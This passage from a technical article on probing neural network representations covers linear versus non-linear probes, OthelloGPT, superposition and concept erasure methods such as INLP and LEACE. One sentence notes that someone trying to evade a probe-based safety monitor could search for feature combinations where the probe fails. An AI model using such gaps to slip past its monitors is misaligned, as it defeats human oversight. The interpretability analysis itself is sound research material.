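Selectivity compares two accuracies and doesn't measure what the rest of the representation holds about the property. It can even rise when that information is removed. Suppose a control task for the film reviews happens to give one label to all four sarcastic kinds of review and another label to the rest. A linear probe gets every control label right by using the third number, but only 90% of the verdicts, so its selectivity is −10. The third number is also the only way to identify the reviews whose verdicts the probe gets wrong. Deleting it leaves the probe's accuracy on the verdicts at 90% but lowers its control accuracy to 90%, so its selectivity rises to 0.

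A low probe score doesn't show that the rest of the representation is uninformative either. On questions about causes, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe for Qwen scored 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042. But when they built a separate direction for each question and rotated the model's representation towards it, the model's accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. They needed the correct answers to build these directions, so the method can't be used to answer new questions. The result suggests that recovering and failed representations differ in ways that vary from question to question, which a single linear probe for the whole task would miss.

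Nor does high selectivity show that the network uses the property.

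## What information do linear probes fail to read?

A linear probe adds up evidence from separate coordinates, so it can fail when the meaning of one coordinate depends on another. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are independent and symmetric about zero, and a property y is the sign of h₁h₂, so that y is 1 when the coordinates have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. The two coordinates together determine y, but neither alone helps predict it.

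Replacing h with −h leaves y unchanged but reverses the sign of the score w·h, so a linear probe without a constant term is right exactly half the time, whatever its weights. With a constant term, the cross-entropy is still lowest when every weight is zero, so the trained probe gives each label a probability of 50%. The linearly usable information is therefore 0 bits, although h holds 1 bit of Shannon information about y. A line chosen to maximise accuracy instead does only a little better, classifying 62.5% of cases correctly if h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed.

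A small neural network can compute

|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|,

which always has the same sign as h₁h₂. For (3, 2) it gives 5 − 1 = 4, and for (3, −2) it gives 1 − 5 = −4. Four hidden neurons are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two numbers, each 1 or −1, in 64 dimensions. A linear probe was 50.1% accurate at detecting whether the numbers were equal. A quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates together, was 100% accurate.

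The film reviews have the same structure. The linear probe got most of the verdicts right only because sarcasm was rare. If half of each kind of review had been sarcastic, the trained probe would have done no better than guessing.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, although its training data included no boards.

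Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best results from any layer:

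| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

OthelloGPT represents along a direction whether a disc is "mine" (m = 1) or "yours" (m = −1), relative to the player whose turn it is. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1, but a linear probe can't multiply m by t. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 76%, close to the linear probe's result.

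The linear probes failed because of the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In their example, a network stores the square of a distance, which we could call a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, depending on which quantity we consider natural.

Later studies support the linear account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found no second linear copy of the board, since zeroing the probe's directions and retraining the probe reduced its accuracy from 99.4% to 33%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours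 are distinct concepts. A separate linear probe for each square can decode the board without revealing how the directions for different squares are related.

### Circles and magnitudes

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles to solve problems such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

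If the days are evenly spaced, with Monday as day 0, we can write day k as

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The first coordinate can't separate Tuesday from Sunday. Tilting the direction slightly separates all seven days but doesn't put them in order. The best linear prediction of the day number k from both coordinates explains only 66% of its variance, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but six places away in the numbering.

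If a representation places the seven days of the week in order around a circle, a linear probe with one score for each day can identify all seven using two directions. A yes-or-no linear probe can detect any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, but it can't detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because no straight line separates those three points from the other four.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes numbers in language models as lying on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. A linear probe could therefore read a number's rough size but miss its position on the circles.

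Networks can also distinguish items by the magnitude of their representations. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, while larger ones learned linear representations.

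As a simplified version, let each of three tokens be 1 or −1 and store them as

h = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃.

When h = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ and each token is 1 or −1, the sign of h gives x₁. Subtracting 4x₁ leaves a number whose sign gives x₂, and then subtracting 2x₂ leaves x₃. But a single cutoff on h gets x₂ right for at most six of the eight possible sequences, and x₃ for at most five. Choosing a different subspace can't isolate the second token, because all three tokens share one direction.

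### More features than dimensions

A linear probe can fail even when every feature has its own direction. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which can work if only a few features are active for any one input.

Suppose a two-dimensional representation has three features. A text in French adds (3, 0), a question adds (0, 3), and a mention of dogs adds (2, 2). No text has all three.

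| Active features | h | Mentions dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | No |
| French | (3, 0) | No |
| Question | (0, 3) | No |
| French, question | (3, 3) | No |
| Dogs | (2, 2) | Yes |
| French, dogs | (5, 2) | Yes |
| Question, dogs | (2, 5) | Yes |

All seven vectors are different, so a lookup table could recover every feature. But no linear probe can detect every mention of dogs without false alarms. It would have to score (2, 2), which mentions dogs, higher than both (0, 0) and (3, 3), which don't. This is impossible because (2, 2) lies on the line between them, so its score must lie between theirs. If no French text were a question, the rule h₁ + h₂ > 3.5 would detect mentions of dogs perfectly.

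Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Let zᵢ be the value of feature i. Linear representation means that

h = Σ zᵢaᵢ,

where aᵢ is the vector that represents feature i. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within some error ε of zᵢ for every allowed input. The example has linear representation without linear accessibility.

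The probe vector that detects a feature can differ from the vector that represents it. For example, the probe vector (1, −1)/3 detects French perfectly in texts that may mention dogs but aren't questions, because it gives 1 for the French vector, (3, 0), and 0 for the dog vector, (2, 2). This probe vector is at 45 degrees to the French vector. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two vectors are almost perpendicular for every feature.

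### How many dimensions does a linear probe need?

Substituting the formula for h into the probe's score gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The last sum is interference from the other active features. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions keep it small when there are m features and at most k are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the results are:

| Method | Number of dimensions |
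|---|---|
| Non-linear recovery | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m is enough |
| Linear probes | (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Even then, the total stays below ε if each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is below ε/k. Overlaps between random directions scale as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

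For a fixed k, the number of features accessible to linear probes can still grow exponentially with the width. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe doesn't significantly change the bound, because neither can reverse the order of two scores.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. Non-linear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear probes about 20,000, compared with a typical model width of 4,096. The calculation assumes that the unknown constants equal 1, so it illustrates how the requirements grow but can't show whether a particular model is wide enough.

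Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that the worst case is too pessimistic. If the feature directions are random and independent of which features are active, much of the interference cancels out. Without noise, linear probes then succeed with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of dimensions is at least

(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

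The number of dimensions needed for this guarantee grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, but the constants still matter. For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the guarantee needs about 15,300 dimensions. It also applies to only one set of active features at a time, so the probe could still fail on some combinations. Someone trying to evade a safety monitor could search for those combinations.

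### Tests on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data with known features to test how probes handle unfamiliar combinations of features. They trained probes to detect whether one feature was above 0.5, left certain combinations out of the training data, and then tested the probes on those combinations. In the three-feature example, the equivalent would be training on everything except French questions. The rule h₁ + h₂ > 3.5 would make no mistakes in training but would wrongly flag every French question as mentioning dogs.

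For each input, their non-linear method searches for a small set of features that adds up to h. Given the true feature directions, this method was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more features, it learned the directions badly and was less accurate than the linear probe.

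Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes. The published version's abstract attributes this to the autoencoder's fixed encoder, which finds the active features in a single step. The updated text instead attributes it to the learned directions, because replacing the encoder with a slower search didn't meaningfully improve recovery.

The differences were much smaller on a real language model. On eight text-classification datasets with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the search method averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. These tests didn't hold out combinations of features, because no public benchmark does so for natural text. The experiments show how superposition could make a linear probe fail, but not how often this happens in real language models.

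### Can a network use what a linear probe misses?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes work because of the transformer's structure. The readout is a matrix, and attention heads use another matrix to copy information between tokens. Each output of such a matrix depends on the representation h only through a projection w·h, as a linear probe's score does, so representations that must produce the same output can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues use this to prove that any feature decoded this way occupies the same subspace in every context.

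The theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it can't show that every feature a network uses is linear. It is most informative at the final layer, where only the linear readout remains. Earlier representations still pass through feed-forward blocks, where each neuron responds to one direction of its input, but four ReLU neurons together can compute the sign of h₁h₂. Later layers can then read the result linearly. Attention also multiplies coordinates from two tokens to compute how much weight one should give the other. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in this way may not follow their theorem.

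In one experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual linear readout. In one run, that readout reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same representations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded. The researchers take this as evidence that linear readouts force representations into a linear form. The run where the linear probe failed also shows that later non-linear components can use information that a linear probe misses. Every layer before a transformer's last block has such components after it.

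### What does a non-linear probe show?

A more flexible probe can find more information, but its success is weaker evidence that the network itself computed that information. In OthelloGPT, the non-linear probe predicted colours by combining features that the network represented separately. Checking the probe's selectivity would help rule out memorisation, but a probe can compute a new property without memorising anything.

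Li and colleagues' non-linear result still showed that training made the board much easier to recover. On an untrained network, their non-linear probes were wrong at least 25.4% of the time, barely better than the 26.7% for linear probes. The mistake was to infer the form of the representation from the kind of probe that succeeded.

A low score can also mean that the input contains too little information, in which case a more flexible probe won't help. *How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. In one experiment, changing the data reduced the share of variance that the probe explained from 64% to 40%, but the ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%. The probe still recovered about the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling, so the representation hadn't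 become less informative relative to the information available in the input.

### Choosing probes by symmetry

Lee and Kondor propose a principle for deciding how flexible a probe should be. Suppose two models always produce the same output scores. Under some technical conditions, they prove that the models' final representations are related by

h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. The choice between h and h′ is arbitrary, so they argue that a family of probes should be equally capable on both.

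Linear probes meet this requirement, because a linear function of h′ is also a linear function of h. Probes restricted to a few coordinates don't, because they depend on the choice of axes. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, so every probe in it is a weighted sum of the same finite set of functions. They prove that the only non-trivial families of continuous functions meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes have degree 1. Quadratic probes have degree 2 and can read the product-sign example.

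Symmetry alone doesn't rule out small neural networks, because their first layer can absorb A and b. The second requirement, simplicity, does rule them out, but simplicity could be defined differently. The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor leave open which changes of coordinates are appropriate in earlier layers.

A full quadratic probe on 5,120 dimensions has about 13 million coefficients, so it can easily overfit. Lee and Kondor therefore use a smaller version,

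(v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + b,

which has about 15,000. Setting v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), with everything else zero, gives exactly h₁h₂.

They tested this kind of probe on whether a subject and verb agree in number, that is, whether both are singular or both plural. The probes took as input the scores of 60 linear probes, 30 for each word, computed from the representations of Pythia models. With the 410-million-parameter model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.955 for the small quadratic probe, 0.872 for the full quadratic probe and 0.755 for a linear combination.

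But the subjects and verbs came from different sentences. The model had never processed them together, so it couldn't have computed whether they agreed. The quadratic probe computed that itself from two separate features.

This is a problem for studying what the model has computed, but not necessarily for building a monitor. Lee and Kondor also combined a score for how risky a request was with a score for whether the model refused it, to detect when the model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The small quadratic probe scored 0.976 on this task, compared with 0.906 for a linear one.

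## Does removing the direction a probe found remove the information?

Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property y, equal to 1 or −1, in both coordinates of a representation h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first coordinate predicts y perfectly. Ablating the probe's direction, w = (1, 0), changes h to (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can predict y perfectly from the second coordinate.

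*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this example to criticise a common test, in which researchers ablate a probe's direction and treat the change in the network's accuracy as evidence of whether the network needs the property. If later layers use the first coordinate, ablation makes the network fail even though y is still available. If they use the second, ablation has no effect even though the network may depend entirely on y.

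The result depends on which probe training finds. Any unit vector w = (a, b) with a + b > 0 gives a perfect probe here. Ablating w leaves y(b − a)(b, −a), which is zero only when a = b.

Early attempts to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings ran into this problem. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that greatly reduced gender bias as the methods' designers had defined it. They could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words, and concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

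### Iterative nullspace projection

If one projection isn't enough, a researcher can keep going. *Null It Out* (2020) turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, which for a yes-or-no property means ablating its direction w.
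3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than chance.

The whole edit is a single matrix,

P = (I − wₘwₘᵀ) … (I − w₁w₁ᵀ)(I − w₀w₀ᵀ),

where wᵢ is the unit vector found in round i. In the two-copy example, the second round removes the second coordinate and nothing is left. The paper explains that one round often fails because several directions can each partly capture the same property.

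### Correlated properties

Each round also removes anything else that lies along the probe's direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can cause serious damage even when the unwanted property and the network's main task have separate coordinates, and the property's own coordinates are enough to predict it perfectly. Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its decision boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

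They illustrate the problem with gender as the unwanted property and profession as the main task. For a numerical version, let h = (p, g), where p is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and g is positive for women and negative for men. Suppose there are six equally common kinds of people:

| Profession | Gender | h = (p, g) | p − g | 7p − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Woman | (1, 1) | 0 | 6 |
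| Nurse | Woman | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 |
| Nurse | Man | (1, −3) | 4 | 10 |
| Surgeon | Woman | (−1, 3) | −4 | −10 |
| Surgeon | Man | (−1, −1) | 0 | −6 |
| Surgeon | Man | (−1, −3) | 2 | −4 |

A probe for gender could use g alone, which would put its closest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Those examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where p has the same sign as g, so giving p some weight moves them further away. The max-margin probe, (1, 1)/√2, gives profession and gender equal weight and increases the distance to about 1.41, but it is no more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this step. If the main-task features predict the property on the examples closest to the boundary, the probe can always increase its margin by giving those features some weight.

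Ablating this direction leaves (p − g)/2 in the first coordinate and its negative in the second, so only the value of p − g remains. This value is never positive for women and never negative for men, so it still reveals a lot about gender. Before the edit, a classifier that predicted profession from the sign of the first coordinate was always right and did not use gender. After the edit, it misclassifies two of the six kinds and gets a value of zero for two more. A second round of INLP would remove the remaining information too.

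Kumar and colleagues also proved that later projections can't undo the damage from the first round, and that enough rounds can reduce the representation to zero. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the main-task features as the correlation between the task and the property increased, until the task classifier was guessing at random. When they started with a classifier that didn't use the property, INLP either made it use the property or lowered its accuracy. This is a problem for amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that the network used the property, because accuracy can drop even when it didn't.

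### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with a formula. The method guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the property from the representation has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same average representation. To see why equal averages are enough, take any linear predictor and replace each h with the average for its class. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss can't go up:

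E[L(Wh + b, y)] ≥ E[L(W E[h | y] + b, y)].

If all the class averages are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small change to W from zero lowers the cross-entropy.

This theorem tells us when one ablation is enough. For a yes-or-no property, let δ be the difference between the two class averages. Ablating w changes it to

δ − (δ·w)w,

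which is zero only if w is parallel to δ. In the film-review example, δ is (4.8, 6.4, 0), or 8w, so ablating the probe's direction does remove all the linearly usable information about the verdict. In the two-copy example, δ is (2, 2) and w is (1, 0), so it doesn't.

One solution is to project out δ itself. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word embeddings and found that one projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, but INLP did better on a test of biased word associations.

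LEACE goes further and finds the smallest edit that guarantees guardedness, measured by the mean squared change in the representations. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ [v·(h − μ)] / (v·δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, assumed invertible. The vector v is the direction of a least-squares linear probe. LEACE measures h along v but subtracts a multiple of δ, whereas INLP measures and subtracts along the same direction.

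For the nurses and surgeons, LEACE leaves a multiple of 7p − g, shown in the last column of the table. Its sign still gives everyone's correct profession, and it averages zero among women and among men. A cutoff of 8 can still give the correct gender for four of the six kinds, because accuracy isn't a convex loss.

### *Refit the Probe*

Jiang tested how much information survives ablation in small networks that had learned one of three tasks:

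- Parity: report whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even.
- Permutations: track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements.
- Bracket depth: report how many brackets are currently open.

For each task, Jiang trained a transformer, two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU) and two newer sequence models (Mamba and Mamba-2). Each network had four layers and a width of 128. Jiang trained each architecture four times per task, for a total of 60 runs.

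Jiang ablated a probe's direction and then trained a new probe on the edited representations. In the transformer's first layer, accuracy on bracket depth was 1.000 before and after ablation. In Mamba's last layer, accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original score. Removing every direction that a multi-class probe used didn't prevent a new probe from recovering the information either.

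The effect on the networks themselves varied. Removing one direction cost close to a third of the accuracy on bracket depth, but no more than 4.9% on parity and permutations. (An appendix gives larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast may be less clear than this.)

Next, Jiang used INLP to remove up to 100 directions and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the four runs. Each loss is a share of the network's accuracy above chance. Chance accuracy is 50% for parity, 17% for permutations and 9% for bracket depth.

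| Task | Network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss, INLP | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
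| Bracket depth | Transformer | 100 | 31.4% | 93.2% | 58.6% |

Although parity is only one bit, a new probe could still predict it with 86% accuracy after 100 of the LSTM's 128 dimensions were removed. On parity and permutations, removing a single direction did little harm, but removing many eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network.

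The bracket depth results are harder to interpret because removing 100 random directions also did serious damage. The comparison is clearer with 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with INLP and 4% with random directions.

The random control shows that the damage doesn't come simply from removing many directions. But it is a weak comparison in another way, because removing 96 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, a quarter of any given vector's squared length. A strong signal along one direction would therefore survive at about half its strength. The control also doesn't show that the networks failed because they lost the parity information itself. INLP may also have removed other information the probes picked up, as Kumar and colleagues warn. Jiang claims only that the networks can't do the task without the removed directions.

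One Mamba network trained on parity was an exception. After INLP removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe scored 51.4%, about chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. Little but normalisation and the readout should follow that layer. Parity may have survived in a non-linear form, which normalisation can make linearly readable because it divides the representation by a measure of its size. But this is a single run, and the results for Mamba on parity varied widely.

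Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Both have a width of 768, and INLP could remove up to 256 directions. Pythia lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random directions were removed. Ablating a single direction in Mamba had caused a drop of only 0.02%.

At this scale the erasure was usually incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs on parity and bracket depth reached chance before the limit, and new probes still predicted parity with average accuracy of 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on what complete erasure would cause. Pythia's loss on parity had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across four runs. Both models are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from these results how many directions INLP would have to remove from a frontier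 model.

### Why the number of rounds isn't a dimension

The number of directions that INLP removes doesn't necessarily equal the number of dimensions a property occupies. A single projection matched 35 rounds of INLP on gender, so the 35 rounds didn't show that gender needed 35 directions. Jin and colleagues note that *Null It Out* describes subspaces with "dozens to hundreds" of directions, and that recent work on video models uses such counts to measure dimensionality.

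Jin and colleagues prove that the count can change even when the information doesn't. They generalise the earlier example (S + N, N), in which S and N are independent standard normal variables and y is the sign of S, to

X = (S + aN, N).

Changing a only shears the coordinates, and anyone who knows a can undo it. The single direction (1, −a) is always sufficient.

The difference between the class averages always points along (1, 0), because N has the same average in both classes. If a = 0, the probe also points along (1, 0), and one round of INLP removes y completely. For any other a, the two directions aren't parallel, so some information about y remains after the first round and INLP needs a second round.

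With a = 1, the probe's direction is (1, −1)/√2. Ablating it changes X to (N + S/2, N + S/2), which still predicts y correctly 64.8% of the time. The next table compares the possible edits.

| Edit | Result | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | (N + S/2, N + S/2) | 64.8% | 0.5 |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Projecting out the difference in averages | (0, N) | 50% | 2 |
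| LEACE | (N, N) | 50% | 1 |

INLP removes two directions and destroys N, which is unrelated to y. Projecting out the difference in averages and LEACE both remove one direction and keep N.

When a is close to zero, the first round leaves so little behind that a practical stopping rule may end the procedure there. Jin and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with 4,000 examples, in which S and N had two coordinates each and every round removed two directions. INLP stopped after one round in all 20 runs with a = 0 or a = 0.25, and took at least two rounds in every run with a = 0.5 or more. With a = 1, it took an average of 5.75 rounds, or 11.5 directions. The representation has only four dimensions, so the rounds can't all have removed new ones.

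The count of directions stays the same after a change of coordinates if researchers adjust the definition of length and angle to match, but they still have to choose that definition. The 66 to 100 directions in Jiang's table therefore depend on the coordinates, the probe and the stopping rule as well as on the network, so they don't measure the dimension of parity.

### Non-linear information after erasure

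LEACE can leave a representation unchanged even when the representation determines the property. In the earlier example of a property that linear probes miss, y is the sign of h₁h₂. Both classes have the same average, so LEACE removes nothing.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attribute can be recovered after LEACE erases it. They used four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and erased one attribute of each pair. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new data, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, because the class averages were no longer exactly equal. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

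Stronger erasure usually costs more of the other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looked for projections that make the whole distribution of representations similar for each class, not only the average. They tested this on BERT representations of short biographies, using neural networks to predict gender and profession:

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
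|---|---|---|
| 768 (original) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Guessing gives 53.5% for gender.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, did better on the same kind of data with a non-linear encoder. After erasure, profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy, and gender with about 56%. They train the encoder to make its output independent of gender, while a decoder that also receives the gender label must be able to reconstruct the original representation. They prove that if both conditions hold perfectly, the output contains no information about gender and as much as possible about everything else. Training may not fully meet these conditions, though, and the proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of gender, whereas Kumar and colleagues' objection concerned cases where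 it isn't.

### Conditional leakage

Even after perfect linear erasure of one of two correlated properties, the edited representation reveals more about the erased property than the other property does by itself. He et al. call this side effect conditional leakage.

Return to the nurses and surgeons, and suppose that a linear score for profession reveals nothing further about gender. It must then have the same average for female and male nurses, A, and the same average for female and male surgeons, B. If a share π₁ of the women and π₀ of the men are nurses, the average scores of women and men differ by

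(π₁ − π₀)(A − B).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so either the two properties are uncorrelated, or A = B and the score doesn't distinguish the professions. He and colleagues prove from this that if an eraser guards a property correlated with profession both overall and within each profession, it must also remove all linear information about profession.

In the example, two thirds of the women and one third of the men are nurses. LEACE preserves profession, so it must leak gender. Among nurses, 7p − g is 4 or 6 for women and 10 for men. Among surgeons, it is −10 for women and −6 or −4 for men. Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore work out their gender from the representation with certainty, even though the representation linearly guards gender.

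He and colleagues found the same effect in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

After LEACE, the best attack that used only the representations detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 from knowing the diagnosis alone. But the representations still added information beyond the diagnosis. When the attacker also knew the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the AUROC was 0.771, far above the 0.5 expected if the representations added nothing. A hospital that compared only the first two scores could miss this. LEACE also reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

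Their alternative applies LEACE within each diagnosis and deliberately leaves the association between tubes and diagnosis in place. For the nurses and surgeons, this would remove g and keep exactly p. On the X-rays, it raised the linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs to 0.865, but the attack within each diagnosis still reached 0.767, because neither version stops non-linear probes. The X-ray result comes from one pair of properties with an unusually strong correlation. The benefit was small in the CelebA pairs, where most correlations were weak.

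A direction and its complement can have the same relationship as gender and profession. Ablating w from the film reviews makes the warm and harsh reviews in each language identical, apart from the mark of sarcasm. Half the reviews in each remaining group are positive, so the complement gives even an ideal observer 0 bits about the verdict. Yet w holds only 0.531 bits of the full 1 bit. The other 0.469 bits require both w and its complement, because sarcasm helps predict the verdict only when the wording is also known. A researcher who ablated w and found that every new probe failed could easily but wrongly conclude that w had held all the information about the verdict.

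## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A network can represent a property without using it. In the film-review example, a linear probe can tell English reviews from French ones without error. Suppose the network outputs only a verdict, given by the sign of h·w. The direction that separates the languages is perpendicular to w, so moving h along it never changes the verdict.

Many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, so their accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore argues that claiming a model encodes a property requires evidence from interventions.

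### Properties the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks represent properties that don't help with the task they are trained on. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell past from present tense, using the network's sentence representations. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

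The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their recurrent networks. The two versions of each training set had the same number of examples.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probe couldn't have succeeded by memorising words, because the key words in its test sentences didn't appear in its training data.

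Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. With randomly initialized embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, whether or not tense had varied in training.

In a simpler experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, but it was less accurate on narrower networks, which may have had less room for irrelevant information.

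These results show that a property can be decodable even when the task doesn't require it. The networks may still have used tense, because a network can use a property it doesn't need.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a network uses a property. They erased the property from a representation with INLP, let the network continue from the edited representation, and measured its accuracy on its own task. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If erasing the property reduced accuracy much more than the control did, they concluded that the network had been using it.

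They tried this on BERT's final layer, just before the model predicts the word at each position. BERT could see those words in this experiment, so its accuracy before the edit was 94%.

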